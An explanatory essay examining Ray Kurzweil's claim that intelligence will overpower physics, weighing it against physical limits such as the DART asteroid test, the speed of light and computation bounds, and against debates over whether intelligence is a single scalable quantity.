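# Critiques of the claim that intelligence can control physical reality

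## What Kurzweil claimed and what the claim assumes

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author, holds that intelligence will eventually control matter and energy and decide the fate of the universe. In short, the view is that "intelligence is more powerful than physics". This claim about what thinking can do to the world is separate from the question of how soon machines will think as well as people. Someone may expect superintelligence (a hypothetical mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field) within a few years and still doubt that it could do whatever it liked with a planet.

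Kurzweil made his name as the inventor of early text-recognition software and a reading machine for the blind. He also developed a music synthesizer that could imitate a grand piano, and in 2012 he joined Google as a director of engineering. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical book chapter on Kurzweil and his circle, describes him as the public face of a movement and his forecasting record as mixed. In 1990 he predicted that a computer would win at chess by 2000, and one beat the world champion in 1997. In 2010 he put his own accuracy at 86 percent, but some independent estimates were much lower. Even a good record of forecasting computers would be weak evidence about the future of galaxies.

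Kurzweil calls the coming change the singularity, a term from mathematics for a point at which a function grows beyond every finite value, as 1/x does when x approaches zero. The mathematician John von Neumann applied the word to technological progress in a conversation that his friend Stanislaw Ulam later recorded. In 1993 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge used it for the arrival of minds greater than human ones, which he expected within thirty years. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, uses it more loosely for a period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it transforms human life irreversibly. *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* calls this vaguer than the older sense, and *The Prophet*, The New Republic's review of his 2024 book, says the term is hard to pin down "by design". Kurzweil does give a definite date, 2045,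 in a set of questions and answers on the website of *The Singularity Is Near*, where he also says he expects the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today.

### The wording, from 1999 to 2024

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil predicted that intelligence would spread outward from Earth until it was strong enough to affect the fate of the universe. He made this the subject of a talk, *The Intelligent Universe* (Kurzweil, 2002), published by the online magazine Edge. In it he complains that cosmologists treat intelligence as irrelevant to how the universe turns out. He argues that intelligence will "trump cosmology", or at least its "dumb" forces, by which he means undirected matter that follows simple mechanical processes. Intelligence will not repeal natural laws, he says, but will manipulate them so subtly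 that it "effectively overrules these laws". He is less careful in the next lines, where he claims that machinery working at the scale of molecules and below lets a civilisation "create any outcome the intelligence of this civilization decides on".

Chapter 6 of Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* has a subheading that reads "Why Intelligence Is More Powerful than Physics". Under it, he argues that matter filled with intelligent processes "nominally follows the laws of physics" but can exploit them so cleverly that intelligence would "at least appear" to be more powerful than physics. In the next sentence he corrects himself, writing that he should say "intelligence is more powerful than cosmology".

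The correction matters because it distinguishes physics, the set of laws, from cosmology, the large-scale history that unfolds under them. A dam changes where a river goes without changing the law of gravity. Kurzweil's considered claim is that intelligence could change the history of the universe in the same way. Critics who accuse him of thinking that minds can suspend natural law are therefore responding to his heading rather than his text, although some of his other passages give more support to the accusation.

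Kurzweil has repeated the idea in interviews. In *The technology of universal intelligence*, he expects all the "dumb" matter in our area of the universe to wake up, and finds it odd that cosmologists who discuss whether the universe will contract again never consider the part intelligence might play in the outcome. The subtitle of his 2024 book *The Singularity is Nearer*, *When We Merge with AI*, emphasizes the merging of people and machines. He still predicts that computers will reach human-level intelligence in 2029, a date his publisher traces to his earlier books.

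### From evolution to saturation

Kurzweil's argument for this claim begins at the Big Bang. He divides history into six epochs according to where information is stored and processed: in atoms, in DNA, in brains, in technology, in a merger of technology with human intelligence, and finally in the universe at large. Each epoch uses the methods of the previous one to create the next. DNA made brains possible, and brains, aided by opposable thumbs, made technology. In his account, technology continues biological evolution, and the whole process has produced growing intelligence from the start.

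The second step concerns how fast the process runs. Kurzweil (2001) argues in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that an evolutionary process uses its best results so far to make the next ones, so its rate of progress grows exponentially. Success also attracts money and people, which makes the rate of growth itself grow. A method such as shrinking the transistors on a chip eventually reaches its limit, and another replaces it. As evidence, he plots 49 calculating machines from the twentieth century by speed per thousand dollars. Speed for a given price doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

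Kurzweil claims that the pace of technological progress as a whole doubles every decade. From this he derives his best-known figure, that the twenty-first century will see about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. If the first decade runs at twice the starting pace, the second at four times, and so on, ten decades give 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years, which is close to his figure. The arithmetic is correct, but critics dispute the assumption that the pace doubles every decade.

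Machine intelligence comes third. Kurzweil expects researchers to work out how the brain operates by scanning and modelling it region by region, and then to run the same principles on faster hardware. In the 2005 book, he predicts adequate software models of human intelligence in the mid-2020s. He expects machines to pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation, by the end of that decade. Unlike brains, such machines could copy a skill from one to another in moments and redesign themselves, and their signals would travel about three million times faster than nerve impulses. He imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and working a thousand times faster, for whom one year would be like a millennium. If they worked a million times faster, an hour would yield a century of progress. A million hours is about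 114 years, so the comparison counts hours of thinking and assumes that progress consists of them.

The argument so far concerns information. Nanotechnology, the engineering of things molecule by molecule, is meant to extend it to matter. Kurzweil foresees robots measured in millionths of a meter that reverse ageing from inside the body and clean up pollution outside it. He also expects that manufacturing devices in the 2020s will turn cheap raw materials and information into almost any physical product. *Reinventing humanity*, an article he published in 2006, extends the programme to "the world with which we interact". Without this step, the argument describes only a very fast thinker with no special control over anything outside its own circuits.

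The last step is saturation, Kurzweil's term for using the available matter and energy for computation as fully as physics allows. He calculates that intelligence will come close to this in and around the solar system during the twenty-second century. After that, he says, intelligence can grow only by spreading outward, and the universe "wakes up".

### Three readings of the claim

Kurzweil's sentences can be read as claims of very different strength, and he does not signal when he moves between them. The modest reading is that intelligence finds ways to use physical laws for its own ends. This fits his remark in chapter 6 that smart matter can "harness the most subtle aspects of the laws", and his example of a civilisation that sees an asteroid coming and destroys it in time. Few people would deny the modest reading, since bridges, vaccines and aircraft are all examples of it.

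The strong reading is that enough intelligence can bring about any outcome that physical law permits. It fits Kurzweil's 2002 line about creating any outcome a civilisation decides on, since the same sentence says that the laws of physics still apply. It also fits the 2005 passage in which a civilisation learns to control gravity and other cosmological forces and to "engineer the universe it wants". On this reading, only a lack of intelligence can prevent a physically possible outcome for long. Successes such as bridges can't prove this, because solving some problems with intelligence doesn't show that intelligence alone is enough to solve the rest.

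On the extreme reading, enough intelligence can get past what now appear to be physical limits, such as the speed of light. Kurzweil is more tentative here. In the 2002 talk he calls it a conjecture that wormholes (hypothetical shortcuts through space) or similar devices would let intelligence fill the whole universe within 300 years. In 2005 he writes that, if he had to bet, he would bet on "circumventing the speed of light" within a couple of hundred years, but he calls this speculation. If that bet is wrong, he says, the spread would take billions of years and would never go beyond the region that light from here can reach.

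Kurzweil makes two claims in these passages, and only the second is extreme. The first is that if the laws of nature allow a way round the speed of light, a sufficiently intelligent civilisation will find it. This applies the strong reading to an unusual case. The bet adds the second claim, that the laws do allow a way round, and no amount of intelligence can make that true if it is false.

All three readings appear within two paragraphs of chapter 6, which moves from harnessing the laws, to bending matter "to its will", to an expansion at "at least the speed of light". Because these are separate claims, the strong reading is neither weakened by refuting the bet on faster-than-light travel nor supported by citing the achievements of engineering. The strong reading is the one worth arguing about because it is far from obvious, does not depend on undiscovered physics, and is essential to Kurzweil's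 vision of the future.

### Good's machine and Yudkowsky's essay

Others had parts of the idea before Kurzweil. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who broke German codes with Alan Turing, wrote in 1962 that a computer able to design a better computer would set off an explosive development in science. He thought it likely by 1978, at a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. His 1965 article, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", contains the best-known version of the idea. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design better ones, which could in turn design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

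*Machines of Loving Grace* quotes the end of that sentence, which adds the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Kurzweil used the passage as an epigraph in 2005 but ended the quotation just before that condition.

Even if every step of Good's argument holds, it establishes only an explosion of intelligence, not yet control over matter. Designing a better computer is intellectual work, but building one also takes physical work, such as mining copper. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer known for his warnings about advanced AI, addressed this gap in a 2007 essay, "The Power of Intelligence". He argued that people associate intelligence with book learning, which seems weak compared with guns or money, even though both are products of human minds. Humans have no claws or armour, but their brains set them apart from other species and they have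 walked on the Moon. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks of intelligence as skill at exams. It is weaker support for the strong reading, because humans also had hands, tools and thousands of generations in which to use them.

Kurzweil looks forward to machines that carry on human civilisation, though he concedes that intelligence is "inherently impossible to control" and that nobody can yet guarantee that future AI will share human values. Yudkowsky fears that it will not. Kurzweil's hope and Yudkowsky's fear rest on the same belief about what a great intelligence could do, so an objection to that belief counts against both.

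### The premises

The strong reading and the future Kurzweil describes both depend on six further assumptions. He defends some of them at length and more or less takes others for granted.

1. **Physical limits do not bind.** Either the limits lie so far off that they make no practical difference, or intelligence gets round them. Kurzweil mostly relies on the first. He accepts that the growth of computation "will hit a wall" in the twenty-second century and thinks the wall is magnificently distant.

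2. **Intelligence scales.** It has to be one quantity, or close enough to one, that machines can keep increasing and that keeps paying off as it increases. Kurzweil writes that machines will augment their capacities "without limit" and tends to measure progress in calculations per second, though he grants that computing capacity alone does not determine intelligence.

3. **Intelligence predicts.** A mind that steers events has to foresee where they are going. Kurzweil counts the ability to build mental models and run "what-if" experiments on them among the key strengths of human thought. In the 2002 talk he also admits a difficulty: the outcome of some processes can be known only by simulating them, and presumably nobody could simulate the whole universe from inside it.

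4. **Intelligence can do without experiment.** If an hour is to hold a century of progress, then trials that take weeks in a laboratory or years in a clinic must shrink to almost nothing, or thought must replace them. Vinge's 1993 paper has the germ of this. People solve problems faster than natural selection because they can simulate the world in their heads, he argued, and machines will run the simulations much faster still.

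5. **Intelligence can act.** Knowing how to do something has to lead, without much loss or delay, to its being done. As a boy Kurzweil loved the Tom Swift Jr. novels, whose hero retreats to his basement laboratory in every crisis and thinks of a way out. He still holds that for any problem there is an idea that will overcome it, and that we can find it. "And when we find it, we need to implement it", he adds, and in the larger argument nanotechnology has to make good that short sentence.

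6. **Intelligence needs neither body, emotion nor situation.** Kurzweil's own position is a little subtler than this. He writes that "we need a body", and he expects future machines to have virtual or nanoengineered ones and to master emotional responses too. But he treats bodies and emotions as parts that a designer can exchange, and a person as a pattern of information that could run on other hardware. The premise fails if thinking depends on a particular kind of living body, with its feelings and its surroundings, in a way that no such exchange would preserve.

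## Whether intelligence can overrule physical laws and limits

The slogan "Intelligence is more powerful than physics" mistakes the laws of physics for forces that can be overpowered. The law of gravitation describes how strongly two masses attract each other at a given distance. The attraction is a force, and another force can balance it. People use the word "gravity" for both, which may be why the slogan sounds plausible. When an aircraft climbs, its wings push air down and the air pushes the wings up. Gravity still pulls on the aircraft as strongly as the law predicts, so the flight confirms both the law of gravitation and the laws of air flow. If the designer had ignored gravity, the aircraft would have crashed.

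Philosophers disagree about what laws of nature are. Some think they summarise everything that happens, and others think they constrain what can happen. On either view, a law cannot be overruled. If a very intelligent machine did something contrary to a supposed law, that would show that the summary was wrong or that the constraint never existed.

Kurzweil mostly agrees, which is why he wrote that intelligence "effectively" overrules the laws. The dispute is therefore about how much intelligence can change while obeying every law. The answer depends on masses, energies and times, and Kurzweil's favourite example includes all three.

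### Deflecting an asteroid

In his 2002 talk, Kurzweil noted that large asteroids hit the Earth every few tens of millions of years, but said, "That's not going to happen again." People would see the next one coming, he said, send up a probe and "blast it out of the sky". He admitted that they would not quite be ready if it came the following year.

Twenty years later, on 26 September 2022, NASA tried a gentler method by flying its DART spacecraft (Double Asteroid Redirection Test) into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres wide that orbits a larger one called Didymos. Neither asteroid threatened the Earth. According to Scientific American's *NASA changed an asteroid's orbital path around the sun*, the spacecraft had a mass of 570 kilograms and a speed of 22,530 kilometres an hour, or about 6.3 kilometres a second. If it had simply buried itself in the rock, it would have shortened Dimorphos's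 orbit of nearly twelve hours by about 7 minutes. Thomas, Naidu and Scheirich (2023), in *Orbital Period Change of Dimorphos Due to the DART Kinetic Impact*, measured a change of 33 minutes, give or take one.

The difference came from debris. The impact threw rock backwards off the surface, and the recoil pushed the asteroid as exhaust pushes a rocket. If all the motion lay along one line, the balance would be

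M × Δv = β × m × U

where M is the asteroid's mass, Δv its change of speed, m and U the spacecraft's mass and speed, and β the factor by which the debris multiplies the push. With no debris β is 1. Cheng, Agrusa and colleagues (2023), in *Momentum Transfer from the DART Mission Kinetic Impact on Asteroid Dimorphos*, calculated that the impact slowed Dimorphos by 2.7 millimetres a second. They could narrow β only to between 2.2 and 4.9, because nobody knew the asteroid's mass. Earlier simulations and laboratory shots had allowed anything from about 1 to 6.

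Later measurements point to the low end. *Direct detection of an asteroid's heliocentric deflection* (2026) puts the density of Dimorphos at about 1,540 kilograms per cubic metre, which gives a sphere 151 metres across a mass of roughly 2.8 billion kilograms. The spacecraft's momentum alone would slow a body of that mass by 1.3 millimetres a second, so the observed slowing of 2.7 millimetres a second implies a β of about 2. The paper also reports that DART slowed the pair's motion around the Sun by 11.7 millionths of a metre a second, which changed their 770-day orbital period by 0.15 seconds. NASA describes this as the first time a human-made object has measurably changed a celestial body's path around the Sun.

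Gravity acted as usual throughout the test. Astronomers timed Dimorphos's new orbit and used the law of gravitation to calculate that it had slowed by 2.7 millimetres a second, a change they never observed directly. They therefore relied on the law even to find out that the test had succeeded.

The European Space Agency's Hera probe has since gone to inspect the damage. IT-Online's *Hera reveals stadium-sized crater from controlled asteroid impact* (2026) reports the first results, which the agency released on 25 November 2026. DART flattened one face of Dimorphos into a crater as wide as the asteroid and left Dimorphos tumbling chaotically, and hundreds of boulders a few metres across now circle the pair. Scientists had debated beforehand whether they would find a crater, a changed shape or neither. In The Straits Times' *New images reveal crater on asteroid struck by DART spacecraft* (2026),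 mission scientist Michael Kueppers says that researchers need this kind of investigation before they can use the method on an asteroid heading for the Earth. Hera has yet to measure the mass of Dimorphos, which should give a firmer value for β. Military Aerospace's *ESA's Hera spacecraft captures images of asteroid impact crater* (2026) reports that the study will take six months.

If an asteroid were on course to hit the Earth, the time available to deflect it would also be limited. *Directed Energy Missions for Planetary Defense* (2016) shows that the distance by which a struck asteroid misses the Earth is proportional to the spacecraft's mass, its closing speed and the time left, and inversely proportional to the asteroid's mass. A change in speed of 2.7 millimetres a second adds up to 85 kilometres a year. A push along the orbit also changes the orbital period, so the drift builds up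 about three times faster. Even so, a DART-sized push on an asteroid like Dimorphos would need about 25 years to move it by one Earth radius.

Few threats would give that much notice. *Assessing the Vera Rubin Observatory's Ability to Discover Asteroid Impactors* (2026) models the warning that a new survey telescope in Chile would provide. The median is 1,218 days, a little over three years, for large impactors and less than a month for those between 10 and 50 metres. Heavier spacecraft, or more of them, can make up for lost time, but a large asteroid could require many launches. For Bennu, which is about 490 metres wide, *Assembled Kinetic Impactor for Deflecting Asteroids* (2020) cites a requirement of 32 conventional impactors, each on its own heavy rocket, even if debris multiplies every push by 2.5. Planners who rehearsed such an emergency assumed 15 years' warning, according to Live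 Science's *Could scientists stop a 'planet killer' asteroid from hitting Earth?*.

Two further cases favour Kurzweil more. The first shows that knowing where and when to push an object can greatly reduce the push needed. The asteroid Apophis will pass close to the Earth in 2029, and astronomers once feared it might later return and hit the planet. According to *Threat Mitigation*, an analysis of slow deflection by a spacecraft's gravity, changing the asteroid's velocity by half a millionth of a metre a second before 2020 could have been enough to prevent such a return. After the 2029 pass, the change would have to be 100,000 times as large, because the Earth's pull magnifies small differences in the approach.

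The other case is an asteroid 10 kilometres wide that is discovered late. *Don't Forget To Look Up* (2022) calculates the minimum energy needed to break up such an asteroid a month before impact and spread the pieces at 5 metres a second. The result is about 7.6 megatons of TNT, less than the yield of a bomb the United States tested in 1954. Physical law therefore permits a rescue with a month to go. But a mind that learned of the asteroid only then, with no suitable rocket built, would know this and still have nothing to launch. This counts against the strong reading, because someone would have had to start building the hardware years earlier.

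### The limits in numbers

More preparation could get round every obstacle so far. Some limits would remain however long the preparation lasted.

The speed of light, c, is about 300,000 kilometres a second. An object of mass m moving at speed v has an energy of mc²/√(1 − v²/c²), which grows without limit as v approaches c. Accelerating a one-tonne probe to 99 percent of the speed of light would take about 5.5 × 10^20 joules, nearly as much energy as humanity uses in a year, and no finite amount would bring it to c. The limit also applies to signals, because in relativity a signal faster than light would, for some observers, arrive before it was sent. Kurzweil concedes that the quantum experiments in which distant particles seem to affect each other instantly transmit only randomness, not a message.

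Computing has limits of its own. Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), asked what the laws of physics allow a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. Part of his answer draws on Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM who showed in 1961 that erasing information has a minimum cost. An erased bit cannot simply vanish. Whatever distinguished a 0 from a 1 passes into the random motion of molecules, which is heat. The least heat per bit is

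E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. In a warm room, at 300 K, this gives 1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. One watt would pay for 3.5 × 10^20 erasures a second.

Existing machines are closer to this limit than one might guess. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, draws up to 700 watts and performs about 10^15 low-precision arithmetic operations a second. Each operation therefore uses about 7 × 10^-13 joules, some 240 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit. But a single multiplication erases many bits, perhaps a few thousand, so the chip uses closer to 100,000 times the minimum. If efficiency improved a thousandfold per decade, the rate Kurzweil assumes for computing, chips would reach the limit in about 17 years.

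However, this limit falls with temperature, and at the 3 K of deep space it is about a hundredth of its room-temperature value. More importantly, it applies only to steps that lose information. John von Neumann had guessed in the 1950s that every logical step must dissipate kT ln 2 of energy, but Lloyd recounts how this proved false. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can carry out any calculation in reversible steps, which in principle need give off no heat. In practice, a machine that makes mistakes has to erase them, which gives off some heat. Kurzweil's supporters can still fairly cite this as a case where a supposed law of computing turned out to be narrower than an eminent expert believed.

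Lloyd's limit on speed has no such loophole. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E needs a time of at least πħ/2E to move from one state to another that is fully distinguishable from it, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant, 1.05 × 10^-34 joule seconds. Flipping a bit is such a move. The number of operations per second therefore cannot exceed

2E/πħ

and dividing the energy among more circuits doesn't help, since each one then runs proportionally slower. Lloyd sets E equal to mc², the whole energy of the kilogram, which is 9 × 10^16 joules. The result is 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second, on about 2 × 10^31 bits of memory.

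The computer Lloyd describes would be impractical. Its memory would be a plasma at almost 600 million degrees, which he compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Even with very few errors, clearing them would take 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun emits. He estimates that a kilogram of ordinary matter, with each atomic nucleus storing one bit, could perform about 10^40 operations a second.

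Anyone who hopes that new physics will loosen the known limits on computation also has to allow for discoveries that tighten them. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing*, for example, argues that gravity lowers Lloyd's larger figure by a factor of a thousand for parallel computers and by a factor of a billion for serial ones.

A defender of Kurzweil can accept all of these numbers and point out how high they are. Lloyd's generous estimate for a computer of around 2001 is 10^14 elementary operations a second, a factor of 10^26 below the limit for ordinary matter. Kurzweil credits all human brains together with 10^26 calculations a second. Even if each of those calculations takes 100,000 elementary operations, one kilogram of matter at the 10^40 limit could do a billion times as many calculations a second as all human brains together. The laws of physics are therefore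 a poor argument against the possibility of machines that greatly outthink people.

But exponential growth uses up even enormous margins quickly. At a thousandfold per decade, a factor of 10^26 lasts 87 years, which fits Kurzweil's own forecast of a limit in the twenty-second century. The margin also applies only to computing speed. A one-kilogram computer that performed 10^40 operations a second would still have only a kilogram's worth of matter and energy for doing anything else.

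### Saturating the universe in 300 years

Kurzweil says growth has to turn outward once it reaches that limit. His estimate of how long it would take to expand through the rest of the universe depends on a second calculation by Lloyd. In *Computational capacity of the universe* (2002), Lloyd applied his limits to everything within the cosmic horizon. All of that matter can have performed at most 10^120 operations since the Big Bang, on at most 10^90 bits. The limit on bits rises to 10^120 if gravity itself can store information.

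Kurzweil reasons that computing capacity grows by a factor of at least 1,000 every decade. Over 30 decades, that makes a factor of 1,000^30, or 10^90, which he says would "exceed Seth Lloyd's estimate of 10^90 bits". The multiplication is correct, but the comparison is invalid because his 10^90 is a growth factor, while Lloyd's is an amount of memory.

The error barely affects the 300-year schedule, which comes out slightly shorter when measured properly. Lloyd estimates that all the world's computers in 2001 held about 10^21 bits. To reach 10^90, they would need to grow by a factor of 10^69, which takes 23 decades at Kurzweil's rate. In operations per second, the world had about 10^23 and the universe allows roughly 10^102, so the required growth is a factor of 10^79, which takes 26 or 27 decades. In *Singularity is Near Epilogue* (2005), Kurzweil gives 10^90 as a number of calculations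 per second and calls such limits "decidedly finite", though he also imagines intelligence spreading into other universes, if that is possible.

The distances are too great for the 300-year schedule. Something moving at the speed of light covers 300 light-years in that time. A sphere of that radius has a volume of about 113 million cubic light-years, and space near the Sun contains three or four stars per thousand cubic light-years. The sphere therefore holds roughly 300,000 to 450,000 stars, less than five millionths of those in the Milky Way, which is one of a vast number of galaxies. This estimate assumes that the expansion begins today, but Kurzweil expects it to start within 200 years. If it took that long, only 100 years would remain for the journey, and the count would fall to between 10,000 and 17,000 stars.

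Computing can't keep growing exponentially, because the volume a civilisation can reach grows only with the cube of the time. Between year 300 and year 310, that volume increases by about 10 percent, while Kurzweil's curve requires computing to grow by a factor of 1,000. Once a civilisation is computing as much as it can with the matter it already holds, its computing can grow no faster than the volume within reach. The accelerating expansion of the universe also limits that volume. By current estimates, light leaving the Earth today will only ever reach about 5 percent of the galaxies now in view. Even a modest domain would be hard to run as a single mind, since a signal would take 1,200 years to cross a sphere with a radius of 300 light years and return.

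Kurzweil knows all this, and offers the 300 years only as a conjecture about how quickly intelligence could fill the universe if the speed of light is not a limit. That limit is the main obstacle to filling it.

Kurzweil suggested possible ways around the speed-of-light limit to Frank Tipler, an American physicist whose own view of the future is even grander. One was to use wormholes that engineers might build or that might survive from the early universe. Kurzweil also cited disputed evidence that the speed of light had changed by 4.5 parts in 100 million, or about 13 metres a second, over two billion years. If natural conditions could change it, he suggested, engineers might amplify the effect. Tipler answered that these proposals contradict the laws of physics as now understood, and that their inventors know they are inventing new laws. His answer is a little too sweeping for wormholes,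 which do appear among the solutions to Einstein's equations. But holding one open for travellers seems to require a kind of negative energy that nobody has found in nearly the necessary amount.

Tipler proposed an alternative that obeys relativity, including its limit on the speed of light. In *The Physics of Immortality* (1994), he argued that the universe will one day collapse, drawing everything together so that light can cross the whole of it again and again before the end. Life could then perform infinitely many computations in a finite time. He told Kurzweil that nobody, however intelligent, can repeal the laws of physics, and also that those laws require intelligence to take over the universe. In 1998, however, astronomers found that the universe's expansion is speeding up, so Tipler has to explain how the acceleration will end and give way to a collapse. Kurzweil's position still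 depends on physics that nobody has discovered.

### Deutsch's argument

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and pioneer of quantum computing, offers the best defence of the strong reading. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that anything the laws of nature do not forbid is achievable, given the right knowledge. His claim doesn't involve suspending any laws, so the objection about laws and forces doesn't apply to it.

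Deutsch reasons that if nobody could ever bring about some physical change, whatever they knew, that permanent failure would be a testable regularity in nature. Regularities in nature have explanations, he argues, and the explanation of this one would be a law of nature or a consequence of one, so the laws would forbid the change. He concludes that either the laws of nature forbid a change or only ignorance prevents it. He adds that creating knowledge takes matter, energy and evidence, and that even the nearly empty space between galaxies contains some of each.

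People often say that some feat is beyond us without naming the law that prevents it. Deutsch's argument is strong against this kind of pessimism. He can fairly ask which law they mean, and a vague sense that the universe is too big or too strange for minds to affect is not an answer.

The step from regularity to law is doubtful, because circumstances as well as laws can explain a regularity. A standard example in the philosophy of science is that there is no solid gold sphere a mile across, and there may never be one. No law forbids it, whereas a law does forbid a mile-wide sphere of uranium-235, which would explode long before it reached that size. The gold sphere would need about 42 billion tonnes of gold, some 200,000 times as much as people have ever mined. Deutsch can reply that his premise concerns failure under any possible knowledge, and that people with enough knowledge could gather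 gold from elsewhere or make it from other elements. This is a good reply, but "given the right knowledge" then has to include the gold, the energy to collect it and the time to do so.

Someone with a rocket on the pad could break up the asteroid found a month before impact, so no law forbids the rescue, and it counts as achievable by Deutsch's test. That doesn't help people without a rocket. Deutsch could correctly reply that they would have built one if they had had the right knowledge ten years earlier. His conclusion is that some possible course of events, with the right knowledge in the right place at the right time, leads to the outcome. The strong reading also requires that a sufficiently intelligent agent can reach that outcome from any starting point.

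Deutsch's conclusion supports Kurzweil's claim about intelligence only if intelligence can supply the necessary knowledge. Kurzweil expects machines to have almost unlimited intelligence, but Deutsch's conclusion is about knowledge, which he says grows when people guess at explanations and then criticise and test them. The two claims would be close if great intelligence could produce whatever knowledge it lacked by thinking alone. Deutsch doesn't assume that it could, and his demand for evidence suggests that it couldn't.

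Deutsch's argument doesn't support the bet on faster-than-light travel, because it leaves open which outcomes the laws of physics forbid. If no signal can travel faster than light, as relativity implies, more knowledge would only make people surer of that limit.

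## Whether intelligence is one quantity that can grow without limit

Even if physics allows a computer that does a billion times as many calculations as all human brains together, the computer wouldn't necessarily be a billion times as intelligent. Kurzweil's argument depends on intelligence being something that a machine can have more and more of, but the meaning of "twice as intelligent" is much less clear than that of "twice as fast."

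Kevin Kelly, an American technology writer and the founding executive editor of Wired, thinks intelligence has many dimensions and that ranking it on a single scale is a mistake. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), an essay on his blog The Technium, he says people picture intelligence as a single quantity, like loudness, with small animals at the low end, geniuses near the high end and machines about to go higher still. But a squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which no human could do, and a pocket calculator beats everyone at arithmetic. Nobody has a scientific way to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence. He concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

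That conclusion goes too far, because a machine that did better than people on every dimension would be smarter than people, whether or not the dimensions can be combined into a single number. Similarly, if one hotel is cheaper, quieter and closer to the station than another, nobody needs a formula for combining price, noise and distance to prefer it.

Kelly doubts that such a machine could exist, because engineers always face trade-offs and a device that does everything does nothing as well as a specialised one. But these trade-offs apply when resources such as space are fixed. A pocket knife has poor scissors because it has to fit in a pocket, while a workshop can have good scissors and a good saw. A large computer can hold a chess program and a calculator without making either worse. Kelly's trade-offs mean that broad ability takes more resources, but they don't rule it out.

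In *More Everything Forever* (2025), a book about Silicon Valley futurism, the science writer Adam Becker, who trained in astrophysics, also objects to treating intelligence as one number. The British futurist David Wood replied in *The most dangerous book about AI ever written* (2025) with a parable about chimpanzees who reassure themselves that no single number captures all the ways in which humans outperform them. They would be right about this, but they would still be in danger from humans. The parable is a good answer to Becker, although it concerns one species' power over another, whereas under the strong reading intelligence has power over everything that physics allows.

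Kelly also asks why intelligence should have no upper limit when every known physical quantity is finite, and why humans might not already be at the maximum. The first question is fair, but the limit could be far above human intelligence. Human brains run on about 20 watts and have to fit through a birth canal, and a data centre has neither restriction.

### The general factor in people

The best evidence that intelligence is a single quantity comes from human test scores. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He suggested that each score combines a general factor, which he called g, with an ability specific to that test and some random error. Later psychologists found that one factor couldn't explain all the correlations, so most now place g at the top of a hierarchy with narrower abilities below it.

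The American statistician Cosma Shalizi attacked the usual argument for g in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007). Psychologists find g by factor analysis, which looks for the weighted sums of test scores that best account for the correlations between tests. Shalizi points out that whenever all the correlations are positive, algebra guarantees that the leading factor is positively related to every test. Finding g therefore adds little to the discovery that the tests are correlated.

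The correlations also don't have to come from a single cause. Shalizi demonstrated this with a version of a model that the psychologist Godfrey Thomson devised in 1914. He gave 1,000 simulated people 2,766 abilities, each set independently at random. He then gave them 11 tests, each of which drew on at least 232 of the abilities, with some overlap between tests. Although the simulated people had no general ability, a single factor accounted for 48 percent of the variation in their scores, and a standard check found no sign of more than one factor. Across a thousand repetitions, a single factor accounted for an average of 29 percent of the variation, which is within the range for real intelligence tests.

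Shalizi argues that factor analysis is no evidence of a general ability, but he doesn't claim to have disproved that one exists. He compares the method to a watch that has stopped at twelve, which is no evidence that it's noon even if it is.

The pseudonymous blogger Dalliard replied in *Is Psychometric g a Myth?* that Shalizi had misstated key facts and left out the best evidence for g. Part of that evidence comes from *Just one g*, in which Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues (2004) analysed the scores of 436 adults on three sets of mental tests. The general factors from the three sets correlated almost perfectly, which makes it hard to dismiss g as an accident of which tests psychologists choose. But Thomson's model can produce the same result if each set of tests draws on enough of the same abilities.

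Some of the disagreement is about what g is supposed to be. In *g a statistical myth*, a commenter on the forum LessWrong quotes Dalliard's view that whether people can be placed on a single scale has nothing to do with how their brains work. Shalizi can accept the scale because he objects only to treating it as the discovery of a cause.

What causes g matters more for Kurzweil's purposes than the IQ scale does. Engineers might find g and strengthen it if it were one mechanism, but if it is the combined effect of thousands of abilities, they would have to improve a great many of them. In either case, IQ scores express a person's rank among other people, so the scale can't be extended very far, and an IQ of 1,000 doesn't describe anything. With an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, an IQ of 200 would belong to about one person in 76 billion, and an IQ of 250 to about one in 10^23.

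### A formal measure with a maximum

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and his colleague Marcus Hutter tried to define intelligence without reference to people. After reviewing dozens of definitions, Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed that it "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They turned this into a formula:

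Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

- **π** is the agent, meaning any rule that chooses the next action from everything the agent has seen and done so far.
- **μ** is an environment, which determines what the agent sees next and how much reward it gets. A game of chess is an example.
- **E** is the set of all environments that a computer can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
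- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- **K(μ)** is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so it measures complexity.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight of the environment, which halves with each extra bit. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20.
- **Υ(π)**, the sum, is the agent's universal intelligence.

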